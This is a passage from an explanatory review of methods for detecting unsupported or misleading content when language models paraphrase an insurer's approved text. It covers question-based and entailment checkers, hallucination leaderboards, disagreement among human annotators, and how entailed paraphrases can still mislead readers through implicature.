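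Two other choices in QuestEval suit news better than insurance. It weights each source question using what it has learned about what news summaries usually include, so a question about a filing deadline could get little weight. It also counts a source question as covered if the summary gives any answer, right or wrong. Under that rule, paraphrase B omits nothing, and only the forward questions can catch its wrong deadline.

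Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021) returned to forward questions in *QAFactEval* and tested which parts of the method matter. Their best version reached a balanced accuracy of 77.5 on validation data. Asking only about names instead of all noun phrases lowered it to 66.4, using the weakest question-writing model lowered it to 67.0, and requiring answers to match exactly lowered it to 68.4. Changing the model that answers the questions lowered it by at most 1.8 points. On the test data, QAFactEval scored 77.8 and QuestEval scored 68.2.

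The best question writer produced long, clumsy questions that took most of their words from the summary. These questions gave the answering model more context, but they also repeated the summary's errors.

### Language models and translation

More recent checks prompt a general language model to do most of this work. *LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has a model write questions in both directions, including "why" and "how" questions that earlier systems rarely asked. The model must reply "UNANSWERABLE" when the text lacks the information. The system then sends the unanswered questions and conflicting answers back to the model as instructions for a revision. The best rank agreement on long documents was 0.68 for consistency and 0.74 for coverage, where 1 is perfect.

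Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025) also used questions to check translations. They designed *AskQE* for English speakers who must decide whether to use a translation they can't read. One model lists the facts in the English source, and an NLI model removes any that contradict the source. Another model writes questions from the remaining facts and answers them twice, once from the source and once from a machine translation of the foreign text back into English.

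AskQE correctly accepted or rejected 75.8 percent of medical translations in which professionals had marked the errors, compared with 68.9 percent for the next best metric. However, a rule that accepted any translation with up to five mismatched answers was right 74.2 percent of the time. AskQE asked only 3.4 questions per text on average, so this rule probably accepted nearly everything. The result is therefore weak evidence that AskQE can pick out bad translations.

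Ki and colleagues also planted errors in translations of COVID-19 information. AskQE gave low scores to translations with altered meanings, but had trouble with changes of intensity, such as "small" to "very small", and with added details that the context already implied. All its questions come from the source, so it can detect an addition only if the addition changes one of the answers. A new sentence about how fast the insurer settles claims might not change any of them.

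*Do LLMs Understand Your Translations?* (Fernandes, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) presents TREQA, which can show the question writer the competing translations so that the questions target the points where they differ. On 180 pairs of literary translations, GPT-4o's questions led to the expert's choice 65.0 percent of the time when it saw the translations and 59.4 percent when it did not. The established metric COMET reached 62.2 percent, five pairs fewer than TREQA's best result. With Claude Sonnet 3.5 as the question writer, showing the translations lowered the result from 63.3 to 58.3 percent.

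On a second collection, made up of novels, Sonnet did better than every version of TREQA in all three languages when it was prompted to mark translation errors directly. Fernandes and colleagues also found that the questions could change between runs even with randomness switched off, so an insurer that wants repeatable verdicts would have to store them.

### What the questions miss

Question-answering checks miss some errors because none of their questions cover them. Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett (2022), in *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization*, counted the wrong words in three sets of news summaries. About 26 percent were outside names and noun phrases, so a standard check would generate no questions about them.

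Paraphrase A is such a case. It keeps the source's noun phrases but changes the verb from "may" to "will". Questions about the trip, the certificate and the deadline all get matching answers, so A passes.

Other errors in a summary carry over into the questions generated from it. In Kamoi and colleagues' study, one summary said a person had collected matchbox labels "for the past 15 years", a period the article never mentioned. The resulting question was "What have I been collecting for 15 years?" If the model rightly finds no answer in the article, the check marks "matchbox labels" as the error, although that part is correct.

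The same thing can happen with A. The question "What will the insurer pay for?" already contains the wrong verb. A strict model may give no answer from the source, so A fails, but the stated reason is wrong. A lenient model answers "a cancelled trip", and A passes. Even the question about C in the table above has this kind of error, because the source sets a deadline for sending the certificate, not for its arrival.

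Copied errors do little harm if the company only wants to accept or reject a whole reply, since the reply is faulty anyway, but they matter when someone uses the check to find the faulty words. QuestEval and QAFactEval were both worse at finding them than a trivial rule that flags words missing from the source.

Kamoi and colleagues had people write 2,186 questions of different lengths for 150 summaries, but these questions did not locate errors better than automatically generated ones at any length. Long questions copied errors from the summaries, and short ones were ambiguous. For example, "Where was there heavy rain?" has one answer in a summary that mentions only Cambridgeshire, but the article also names Norfolk and Lincolnshire.

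Finally, two answers can share nearly all their words and still differ in scope or certainty. The source's answer to when the insurer may pay is "if you send us a doctor's certificate within 30 days". Paraphrase D's answer adds "only" in front, yet the word overlap is 0.95. The opposite error occurred in 8 percent of the cases that Wang and colleagues inspected, where both answers were right but were worded too differently to get a high overlap score. QAFactEval instead uses a model trained on human ratings of answers, which helps with synonyms but has no special rule for "only".

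A company can avoid some of these problems because its approved source rarely changes. Staff can write the source questions once, check them, and reuse them for every paraphrase. These questions can't copy an error from a paraphrase that doesn't exist yet. They can also cover points that noun phrases miss:

- "Is payment certain once the customer has sent the certificate?" The source implies that it isn't, but A implies that it is.
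- "Could the insurer pay without a certificate?" The source leaves this open, but D rules it out.

*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) takes a related approach, with a fixed checklist for summaries. One question on the list is whether the summary presents uncertain or conditional information as certain. A fixed list can't anticipate every addition, so the company would also need questions drawn from each new paraphrase.

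### Is it worth running both checks?

Question-based checks usually take more computing than entailment checks. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (2021) describes them as easier to interpret but computationally demanding. QAGS generates 100 candidate questions for each summary and answers 20 of them from both the summary and its source. An NLI model needs only three scores to compare a three-sentence reply with the insurer's one-sentence source. Language models reduce the difference because one prompt can hold many questions. The method in *LongSumEval* needs about four prompts to check both directions, and storing the source questions would eliminate one.

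Fabbri and colleagues found that question-based and entailment checks were close in accuracy. QAFactEval, which uses questions, scored 77.8, about two points above the best entailment check. A combination of question and entailment scores, tuned on a small set of human labels, reached 79.5. Tuning either method alone on the same labels brought no improvement, which suggests that the two catch partly different errors. All these models are much weaker than today's, so the size of the gain may differ with current models.

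Kamoi and colleagues recommend entailment instead. They argue that an unambiguous question has to repeat almost the whole sentence, so answering it is a weak entailment test. This is a good argument about sentences that the source does not support. It doesn't apply to paraphrase B, which the source does support, because comparing answers checks whether the two deadlines are the same, which entailment does not check.

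For the insurer's examples, a strict entailment check should catch A and D, and simple noun-phrase questions in both directions should catch B and C. Rejecting a reply when either check fails would therefore catch all four, but it would also increase false alarms. If each check wrongly rejects 10 percent of sound replies, the pair could wrongly reject up to 20 percent.

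## How often do current models add something, and do people agree when they do?

How much an insurer needs these checks depends on how often its model adds something. Most published rates come from summarization, and a checker usually counts the additions, so the rates reflect the checker's errors as well as the model's. Two public rankings include scores for the leading models of late 2025, but newer models may do better.

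### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting unsupported text, has ranked language models since 2023. Each model summarizes the same set of texts, and Vectara's detector, HHEM, scores each summary from 0 to 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a "hallucination", the field's usual word for unsupported or false content. A model's rate is the share of its summaries that count as hallucinations. Vectara excludes refusals from the rate and reports them separately.

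The original texts were short, with a median length of about 217 words, and their sources included the BBC, CNN and Wikipedia (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*). As models improved, their scores bunched together at the top, so in late 2025 Vectara switched from 1,000 articles to a private set of more than 7,700, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The new set covers fields such as law, medicine and finance, and about half of it is technical or otherwise complex. Under the new prompt, the model must use only the passage, infer nothing and keep the summary under a fifth of the original length.

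Rates rose sharply after the switch. The best model at launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had a rate of 3.3 percent. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 percent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 percent. Vectara retested models from the old ranking, so the rise came from harder material rather than worse models. Within the new set, rates were also higher for long and complex texts.

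Vectara has a commercial interest in these numbers, and its announcement ends by offering readers the detector and the corrector. Keeping the texts private stops developers from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from checking the verdicts. A bigger difficulty is that the detector makes mistakes of its own. If r is the true share of summaries with an error, t the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of sound summaries that it flags by mistake, then

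measured rate = r × t + (1 − r) × f

Vectara's announcement doesn't give the detector's true positive rate (t) or false positive rate (f) for the new texts. If t were 80 percent, Gemini 3 Pro's measured rate of 13.6 percent would mean a true rate of 14.9 percent if f were 2 percent, but 5.1 percent if f were 10 percent.

Unless the detector is worse than chance, Flash-Lite's low score means f can't exceed 3.3 percent on that model's summaries. If the same limit held for Gemini 3 Pro, at least 10.7 percent of its summaries would really contain an error. But the limit may not hold, because a model that rewords heavily may trigger many more false flags than one that mostly copies sentences. Hobbs and Hinson's checker raised many false flags on heavily paraphrased summaries. A low rate on this leaderboard could therefore partly reflect copying, which is of little use to a company that wants plainer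 language.

### FACTS Grounding

The second ranking, FACTS Grounding, comes from Google DeepMind (2024), which also builds models. In this test, a model answers a request using a supplied document. Judge models first disqualify answers that don't properly address the request, then check the remaining answers against the document. The original version had 1,719 examples and averaged the verdicts of three judges, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Google DeepMind (2025) included an updated version in a larger set of tests that December. According to The Decoder's *FACTS benchmark shows that even top AI models struggle with the truth*, models must answer the updated test based solely on a long document, and other AI models still do the judging.

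The scores in *The FACTS Leaderboard* are for answers that pass, so subtracting them from 100 gives a failure rate to set beside Vectara's.

| Model | Vectara, summaries flagged | FACTS Grounding, answers failed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% | 31.0% |
| GPT-5 | over 10% | 30.4% |
| Grok 4 | over 10% | 45.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro fails FACTS Grounding more than twice as often as it fails the other test. Part of the gap comes from FACTS Grounding's quality check, which fails even a fully supported answer if it doesn't do what the user asked. The 31 percent failure rate on FACTS Grounding therefore includes failures that aren't additions. The two tests also use different tasks and judges.

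Longer answers are also more likely to fail when a single error counts against the whole text. If each sentence independently has a 1 percent chance of containing an addition, about 3 percent of three-sentence replies will contain one, compared with about 26 percent of thirty-sentence replies. An insurer's reply is short and its source is shorter, so its rate may well be lower than the rate in either column, but neither test measures that case.

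FACTS Grounding is independent of Vectara but not of the models it ranks. One of those models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, is also a judge, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher Grounding score than GPT-5 (74.2 against 69.6). This doesn't show that the judging is biased, but a company choosing between suppliers should want a test that neither supplier runs.

### Broader claims and bank customers

A model can also add to a source by broadening one of its claims. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that went further than the original, as when "the drug was effective in these patients" becomes "the drug is effective". DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26 to 73 percent of cases, even when the prompt asked for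 accuracy. In a direct comparison with human-written summaries, the odds of a broad generalization were 4.85 times as high for the models (95 percent interval 3.06 to 7.70).

These rates are far above Vectara's, although the models are older and the tests measure different things. The study matters to an insurer because dropping a limit can look like harmless shortening. "The drug is effective" is shorter than the original but makes a broader claim, which the original does not entail. Paraphrase A has the same fault because it replaces "may" with "will". Newer models in the study tended to do worse than older ones, so an insurer can't assume that upgrading will fix the problem. But all ten models date from early 2025 or before, and the trend may have changed since.

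Evidence from real customer service is thinner. Dhavalikar and Vijayan (2025), in *Utilizing Large Language Models for Focused Conversational Assistants*, built an assistant for a bank. They first tried to control a language model by prompt alone, telling it to stay within the bank's business, base its answers on the bank's data and avoid unsolicited financial advice. The model still made mistakes after several rounds of tuning. When a customer asked how to reduce the interest rate on a loan, it gave unrealistic advice instead of explaining the bank's repayment schemes. When asked how banking had changed since Covid, it should have declined to answer, but it answered from what it had learned in training.

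Dhavalikar and Vijayan give examples but no rate of additions. Their examples show that an instruction to stay with the source can fail on ordinary questions. To address this, they let the language model answer only the less sensitive requests and used programmed or fixed replies for the rest.

The test of the final system also shows why such rates are scarce. Five people, three as customers and two from the bank's side, rated their satisfaction with 40 of the language model's replies, and a similarity score measured how close the replies were to the bank's preferred answers. Neither measure counts additions, and they may even raise the satisfaction ratings, since the raters liked one group of replies for its detailed explanations.

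### Harmless additions are still additions

Human readers avoid some of the problems with automatic counting, but someone has to tell them what to count. Bao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FaithBench*, had eleven annotators, most of them specialists in such errors, mark the unsupported parts of 660 summaries written by ten models. Each marked passage received one of three labels:

- "Unwanted" means that the source contradicts the passage, or that neither the source nor general knowledge supports it.
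- "Benign" means that the passage is clearly not in the source, but world knowledge, common sense or logic supports it and a reader would accept or welcome it.
- "Questionable" means that people could reasonably disagree about whether it is an error at all.

Each summary was then given the worst label found on any of its passages, from benign (mildest) to unwanted (worst). The percentages below show how much a model's rate depends on which labels are counted.

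| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 52 | 66 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44 | 54 | 62 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 | 62 | 84 |
| Mistral 7B | 69 | 79 | 85 |

These rates don't reflect everyday use, because Bao and colleagues deliberately chose source texts whose summaries the automatic detectors had disagreed on, and the models are now old. The difference between the columns still applies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the fourth-lowest rate of unwanted content among the ten models, but tied for seventh when benign content was included.

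The last column is the relevant one for a company whose rule is to add nothing. FaithBench's annotators might well call "We settle most claims within a week" benign, but under the insurer's rule it is still an addition, and a customer who waits three weeks will not consider it harmless.

The benign label includes one kind of statement that the specification allows. For example, the claim that a certificate sent on day 20 is in time is missing from the source's wording, but it follows from "within 30 days" by arithmetic. The last column may therefore slightly overstate the number of real additions. An insurer that uses these categories should split "benign" into claims that follow from its approved list and claims that rest on outside knowledge, and forbid the second kind.

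When grading detectors in FaithBench, Bao and colleagues grouped benign summaries with the fully consistent ones, so a detector lost points for correctly catching a benign addition. A company that forbids even benign additions therefore can't tell from the scores which detector would suit it. The best detector, a GPT-4 Turbo judge, reached a balanced accuracy of only 58 percent, where guessing gives 50. The score is low in large part because the test used cases on which detectors disagreed.

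The annotators often disagreed with one another too. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was 0.75 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted ones and 0.58 when "questionable" was a separate category. Even specialists miss such errors on a first reading. In the first round, when people worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as 0. It rose considerably after they discussed their differences, although Bao and colleagues encouraged them to keep their judgments when confident.

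### Giving the judge examples that people have labelled

Tamber and colleagues, several of them from Vectara, used the FaithBench labels to build a better judge. The older leaderboard used the open version of Vectara's own detector. In the team's tests, that version averaged only 66 percent balanced accuracy across four collections of summaries when it read each summary whole, while GPT-4o reached 77 percent with its best prompt.

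To judge a summary, their system, FaithJudge, first shows a judge model other summaries of the same article, with the errors people marked in them. FaithBench has ten summaries of each article, so each could be tested with the other nine as examples. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy on the clear cases was 84 percent, compared with 69 percent for the best prompt without examples.

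The breakdown by label is more useful to an insurer:

| Label from annotators | Summaries | Accepted by FaithJudge |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 203 | 176 (87%) |
| Benign | 84 | 50 (60%) |
| Questionable | 67 | 29 (43%) |
| Unwanted | 396 | 74 (19%) |

The 84 percent figure excludes the two middle rows. If benign additions count as errors, FaithJudge missed 124 of 480 faulty summaries, or 26 percent. It had learned from examples in which people marked benign content as a separate, milder category, so a judge shown stricter examples might do better.

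FaithJudge also ranked the ten models differently from Vectara's older leaderboard. Counting all three kinds of error, FaithJudge disagreed with the human annotators on the order of 6 of the 45 pairs of models, and the leaderboard disagreed on 16. A random order would be expected to differ on about 22. *FaithBench* had earlier described the leaderboard's order as broadly in line with its own, so the comparison depends on the version of the detector and the data. These disagreements are still a reason not to choose a model because it ranks slightly higher.

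FaithJudge needs labelled examples for every source, which rules it out for a chatbot that reads new documents each day. It is more practical for approved text, which changes rarely and which a company reuses thousands of times. An insurer could have staff label ten paraphrases of each approved sentence, including some with additions that sound helpful, and give them to the judge as examples. In Tamber and colleagues' tests, the judge caught more errors when it had more examples, but it also raised slightly more false alarms.

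### Do people apply the rule they are given?

All these comparisons treat the human label as correct. But a tired reader may approve a summary that is mostly right, even if one sentence has no support. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) tested this in *Averaging Bias*, using four benchmarks that give each summary a single label. They had five judge models rate every sentence, then measured whether the label correlated more closely with the summary's lowest sentence rating, which follows the strict rule, or with the mean.

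For each benchmark, a person also reread up to 25 summaries that were labeled "faithful" even though all five judges had rejected at least one sentence. The correlations in the table are for the most accurate judge, Qwen3-32B.

| Benchmark | Correlation of label with minimum | Correlation of label with mean | "Faithful" summaries with a sentence all five judges rejected | Rejected sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
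|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

On AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, the mean fitted the labels better for all five judges. On the other two benchmarks it did so for only three of the five, and by small margins. Small margins don't rule out that many of those labels came from averaging. In a simulation based on AggreFact-CNN, the mean led by only 0.03 even when an averaging rule produced 60 percent of the labels.

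Judges' errors could also explain this result. One mistaken rejection changes the minimum completely and the mean only a little, so noisy judges would favor the mean even if people followed the strict rule. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how high a judge's error rate could be before it invalidated the test. They estimated the actual rates from 492 sentences that a person had labelled, and every judge was below the limit. The best judge disagreed with that person on 10 to 14 percent of sentences.

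HaluEval is weaker evidence about human readers than it appears, because its labels may reflect where a summary came from more than anyone's overall impression of it. ChatGPT wrote the summaries labeled faulty. Those labeled sound are the reference summaries that came with the news articles, and some of them contain stray website text. The reread sentences still show that some of the labels are wrong.

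AggreFact-Other matters more here because it comes from LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark used to produce the accuracy figures for entailment checkers. If many texts labelled "supported" contain a missed error, a checker that flags the error is marked wrong, and one that accepts the text is marked right. The benchmark would then make strict checkers look worse than they are. Much of LLM-AggreFact consists of single sentences, which Zhang and colleagues left out of this analysis, so the problem may not affect the whole benchmark equally.

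### When people see the model's reasons

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had people review disputed labels in two older collections of news summaries, QAGS-C (235 summaries) and SummEval (1,600). GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash first checked the summaries, and each model gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported words it found. Two people then reviewed cases where the two models and the original label did not all agree, covering all 41 in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval.

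The two reviewers agreed in 88 percent of the QAGS-C cases and 83 percent of the SummEval cases. When both models contradicted the original label, the final decision favored the models in 71 percent of cases in QAGS-C and 87 percent in SummEval. The reviewers sided with the models much more often when the models reported an error than when they accepted a summary. Across the two collections, both models reported an error that the label did not record in 44 cases, and the reviewers upheld 43 of them. Both models accepted a summary that the label called faulty in 40 other cases, and the reviewers agreed with the models in 27.

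That fits the idea that people overlook errors more often than they invent them. Averaging can't be the whole reason, because the original QAGS-C annotators judged each sentence separately, and a summary counted as sound only if all its sentences were. The annotators may have missed details.

But the reviewers were not neutral, because they were two of the paper's authors and saw both models' verdicts and reasons before deciding. A specific accusation with quoted words is persuasive, and agreeing with it is easier than rereading a whole article to refute it. If the reviewers still disagreed after discussion, a majority vote that included the two models settled the case. A fairer test would have hidden the source of each argument and included an equally detailed defense of the summary.

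### Models, checkers or labels?

The QAGS-C results give a rough estimate of how often a checker's apparent errors are really errors in the labels. Gemini disagreed with the original label on 29 of the 235 summaries. A normal benchmark would count all of these as Gemini's mistakes, but the reviewers sided with Gemini in 21 of them. GPT-5 Mini had 33 apparent mistakes, and the reviewers sided with it in 16. By this count, the labels were wrong in about half to three quarters of the apparent errors. The true share is probably lower, because the reviewers had read the models' arguments.

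The review reversed 22 of the 235 labels, or 9 percent. Sixteen changed from sound to faulty and six from faulty to sound. The reviewers did not recheck summaries where both models agreed with the label, so any mistakes shared by all three remain in the labels.

The leaderboards' results can't be divided this way, because neither leaderboard publishes human labels for the outputs it scores. But bad labels can't explain away the models' errors. People confirmed unsupported content in many of the FaithBench summaries, and the later studies suggest that human readers miss real errors more often than they report false ones. It is still unknown how often a model of late 2026 adds something when it restates one or two approved sentences for a customer.

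An insurer would have to measure that on its own text. The labelling studies suggest having two people judge each claim, rather than the reply as a whole, and work separately before either sees a model's opinion. The model's reasons are useful afterward for prompting a second look at replies that both people passed.

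## Can a paraphrase mislead when every statement in it follows from the source?

Paraphrase B changes the insurer's deadline from 30 days to 10: "We may pay for a cancelled trip if you send us a doctor's certificate within 10 days." This sentence follows from the source, because anyone who sends a certificate within 10 days has also sent it within 30. A perfect entailment check would therefore accept B. Yet a customer who reads it on day 12 will think the deadline has passed, and may give up a claim that the insurer might have paid.

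B states nothing new, but it suggests a deadline that the source does not support. Asking about the deadline exposes this change, but finding such cases in general requires some account of how readers form beliefs from what a text states.

### How a true sentence produces a false belief

The standard account comes from *Logic and Conversation* (1975), by the philosopher H. P. Grice. Grice assumes that people in conversation normally cooperate, and that each expects the other to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires at that point. He calls this the cooperative principle and spells it out in several maxims. Under the maxim of quantity, speakers should give as much information as the exchange requires. Under others, they should have evidence for what they say, be relevant, and be clear and orderly.

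In one of Grice's examples, two people are planning a trip through France. One asks where a friend lives, and the other replies, "Somewhere in the South of France." The reply is less informative than the questioner needs. If the speaker is cooperating, naming a town would probably mean guessing, so the reply implicates that the speaker doesn't know which town it is.

A customer can reason about B in much the same way:

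1. The insurer has told me that it may pay if I send a certificate within 10 days.
2. I need to know how long I have, and the insurer knows its own deadline.
3. If I had longer, a cooperative insurer would have told me.
4. So I have 10 days.

The customer reaches a firmer conclusion than the traveller because an insurer must know its own rule. John Stuart Mill recognised that the speaker's knowledge matters, in a passage quoted in *Saying, meaning, and implicating*. Someone who hears "I saw some of your children today" may infer that the speaker did not see them all, but only if they assume the speaker knew whether those were all the children.

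Grice points out that a person can say something true while implicating something false. A speaker who quietly breaks a maxim is liable to mislead, and B quietly breaks the maxim of quantity.

Speakers can also cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves, which helps distinguish conveyed content from asserted content. "We may pay if you send a certificate within 10 days, and in fact you have 30" is odd but consistent, so the 10-day deadline in paraphrase B is only conveyed. "We will pay if you send a certificate, but we may decide not to" is contradictory, so the promise of payment in paraphrase A is asserted. Context can cancel an implicature too. If the customer had asked, "I can get you the certificate within 10 days, is that all right?", B would just repeat the customer's number and would suggest no deadline.

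Grice also observed that an implicature that depends on what a person said usually survives rewording, because other ways of saying the same thing carry it too. The exceptions are implicatures that depend on how it was said. A reviewer who writes that a singer "produced sounds closely matching the score of a song", instead of "she sang the song", implies that the performance was dreadful. A paraphrase that keeps the asserted content exactly should therefore keep most of the source's implicatures. New ones are most likely where the paraphrase is less informative than the source, as in B, or is phrased unusually.

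### "Some", "stopped" and "if"

Mill's example is a *scalar implicature*, in which using a weaker word suggests that a stronger one would be false. Suppose a policy covers all dental treatment and the paraphrase reads, "Your policy covers some dental treatment." The source entails this, but the customer will conclude that the policy excludes something. According to *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), "some" reliably suggests "not all", while "warm" is a weaker sign of "not hot". A checker that flagged every weaker word would therefore raise many false alarms.

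A *presupposition* is something a sentence takes for granted. "We have stopped charging a fee for late certificates" presupposes that the insurer once charged one. Speakers can cancel an implicature but not a presupposition like this one. For example, the blog The Grice Club (2017) notes that nobody can sensibly say that John has stopped smoking but never smoked. In a plain statement like the one about the fee, the presupposition is also an entailment, so an entailment check can test it. Questions are harder to check because they assert nothing. A check of asserted claims would find nothing to reject in "Have you paid the claim fee yet?", but the customer would still learn from it that there is a claim fee.

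*Conditional perfection* is the habit of hearing "if" as "only if". A customer who reads "If you book online, we waive the fee" will probably conclude that people who book by phone must pay it. *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021) calls this inference natural but logically invalid, and notes that linguists have studied it since a 1971 paper by Geis and Zwicky.

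Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how often 313 native speakers of Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish read "if" as "only if". In one item, Mary said that Paul would get 50 euros if he mowed the lawn, and the lawn has not been mowed. Participants had to say whether, based on Mary's words, Paul got the money. In items of this type, more than 88 percent of answers were "no". That figure may somewhat overstate how common the "only if" reading is, since a "no" could also mean that Mary's words don't settle the matter.

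Readers don't treat every "if" this way. Another item said that if John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven, and that he is not hungry. In items like this, 57 percent of answers were that the pizza was there anyway. A customer-service equivalent is "If you have questions, our office is open until six," where the office is open until six whether or not the customer has questions. Since the word "if" is the same in both cases, readers rely on what they know about lawns, pizza and offices to tell them apart.

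### Valid logic, misleading conclusions

Some fact-checking systems translate a claim into formal logic and accept it if it follows from verified premises. *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* (Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao, 2026) argues that this method can't detect misleading claims, which it defines as claims that are factually correct but imply something false or unsupported. People's inferences differ systematically from those of formal logic, so a valid conclusion can lead readers to an invalid one.

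Chan and colleagues illustrate this with five valid derivations, all from the single premise that tariffs for France will go up 10 percent.

| Valid step | Conclusion | What readers infer |
|---|---|---|
| A, so A or B | Tariffs will rise for France or for some other European countries. | Tariffs for other countries may rise. |
| A, so A and A | Tariffs for France will rise 10%, and tariffs for France will rise 10%. | There will be two rises in a row. |
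| A, so if B then A | Unless interest rates fall, tariffs for France will rise. | If interest rates fall, tariffs won't rise. |
| A, so if not A then B | If tariffs for France don't rise, French goods will flood the market. | If tariffs do rise, French goods won't flood it. |
| A, so possibly A | It is possible that tariffs for France will rise. | It is possible that they won't. |

The last row matters most for customer text. If an approved source promises "We will pay" and the paraphrase reads "We may pay", the source entails the paraphrase, but the customer now doubts a firm promise. This is paraphrase A in reverse. The third row is also realistic. "Claims are free" entails "Claims are free if you file online", which suggests a charge for filing by post. The odd-looking second row has a counterpart too, since a reply that mentions a 20-euro fee in two sentences could make a customer expect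 to pay it twice.

The fourth row is less convincing because the step is valid only when "if" is read as it is in basic logic, where a conditional is true whenever its first part is false. Few English speakers would agree that the tariff premise supports any claim about a flood of French goods. A better translation of "if" would make the step invalid, so there would be no need to ask what readers infer from the conclusion.

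Chan and colleagues ran no experiment for this position paper. They rely on earlier work in psychology and linguistics for their claims about what people infer. Their examples show that valid statements can mislead, but not how often a model would write such statements.

### True events in a misleading order

Chan and colleagues also give the example "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." Readers assume that the fight came first and helped cause the decision. If John had decided before the fight, the sentence misleads them even though both of its parts are true.

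A paraphrase of instructions can also mislead by changing their order. Suppose an approved source tells patients to call the helpline, then pay the clinic, then send in the bill. The paraphrase reads, "Pay the clinic, call our helpline and send us the bill." All three actions are in the source, but a patient who follows the new order may pay for treatment before learning that the insurer won't cover it.

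Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested whether checkers detect such changes in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. They started from 1,303 correct summaries of books and television episodes. GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, a program shuffled them, and the model wrote a new account in that order. They made four deceptive versions of each summary, from heavily to barely shuffled. Annotators read 200 of these versions and found that nearly all kept the individual events intact but changed the overall meaning.

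The scores below are the probability, in percent, that a checker rates a correct summary above a deceptive one. Guessing gives 50.

| Checker | What it examines | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FactScore | each atomic claim | 50.5 |
| SummaC, simple version | each sentence | 51.6 |
| AlignScore | each sentence | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | the whole text | 64.2 |
| DoveScore | each fact, plus the order of events | 65.3 |

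FactScore also used GPT-4o-mini, so the same model did about 14 points worse when it checked the claims one at a time. A larger model would have the same weakness, because a checker that tests each event separately has no information about the order of events.

DoveScore is the remedy that Zheng and colleagues propose. It separates events from descriptions, checks each against the source, and then compares the order of the supported events:

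order score = 1 − (pairs of events in the wrong order / all pairs of events)

DoveScore = α × (share of events supported × order score) + (1 − α) × share of descriptions supported

Here α is the proportion of facts that are events. The clinic instructions contain three events and no descriptions, so α is 1. One of the three pairs of events is in the wrong order, so the score is 0.67. Checking the claims separately would give a perfect 1. In the tests, however, DoveScore was only one point better than the plain judge, and it scored 57.9 on the barely shuffled versions, which is close to guessing.

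Some of these accounts probably state the false order outright instead of only suggesting it, because GPT-4o-mini wrote them from instructions that placed each new event after the previous ones. The models tested are also small and dated, and the summaries average 259 words, so a current judge model reading a three-sentence reply would probably do better.

### Checking what readers would infer

Chan and colleagues propose "claim expansion" to catch misleading conclusions. A language model lists the inferences that people are likely to draw from a claim, including illogical ones. A logic system then tests each inference against the verified premises, and the claim's score is the share of inferences that pass. If the model has low confidence in an inference, the score can give it less weight or exclude it.

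For paraphrase B, the list might include "A certificate sent on day 8 is in time", "The certificate goes to the insurer" and "A certificate sent on day 20 is too late." The source supports the first two and contradicts the last, so B scores 0.67. As with entailment scores, an average can hide the one inference that matters, and an insurer would do better to reject a reply for any unsupported inference. The check then depends heavily on the quality of the list, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that a model may invent inferences that no reader would draw, or ones that reflect social bias.

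A more basic problem with testing the inferences by logic alone is that a verbatim copy of the source can fail. Many readers of the insurer's sentence will infer that they can't be paid without a certificate, which doesn't follow logically. The specification avoids this by comparing what a reader takes from the paraphrase with what the same reader takes from the source. An insurer should therefore expand both texts and flag an inference from the paraphrase only if neither the source nor its readers' usual inferences support it. A verbatim copy then passes, and B still fails because readers of the source infer a 30-day deadline.

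One of three objections Chan and colleagues consider is that a system could keep the logical test and add a second test. They reply that requiring a claim to pass both would reject inferences people rightly accept. For example, people infer "the Fed may not raise rates" from "the Fed may raise rates", although the inference is logically unsound. Rejecting a claim only when it fails both tests would let through the misleading claims in the table. This reply is fair for general fact-checking but weaker for an insurer, which can send the approved text whenever a paraphrase fails. Wrongly rejecting a paraphrase then does little harm, so the insurer can reasonably require both tests.

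Another objection is that people who want to deceive prefer simple assertions to elaborate "if" and "or" statements. Chan and colleagues answer that automated systems could learn to write statements that pass a logical filter and still mislead. This could happen without anyone at the insurer intending it. If a system writes several drafts and keeps those with the best entailment scores, that selection does not penalize B.

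The last objection is that a system could show users its derivations and let them decide. Chan and colleagues doubt that many users would read the derivations or notice what is misleading, and giving that job to another model brings back the original problem. A derivation of B would at least show the customer the 30-day rule, but showing the approved sentence would do the same.

### Can models predict what readers infer?

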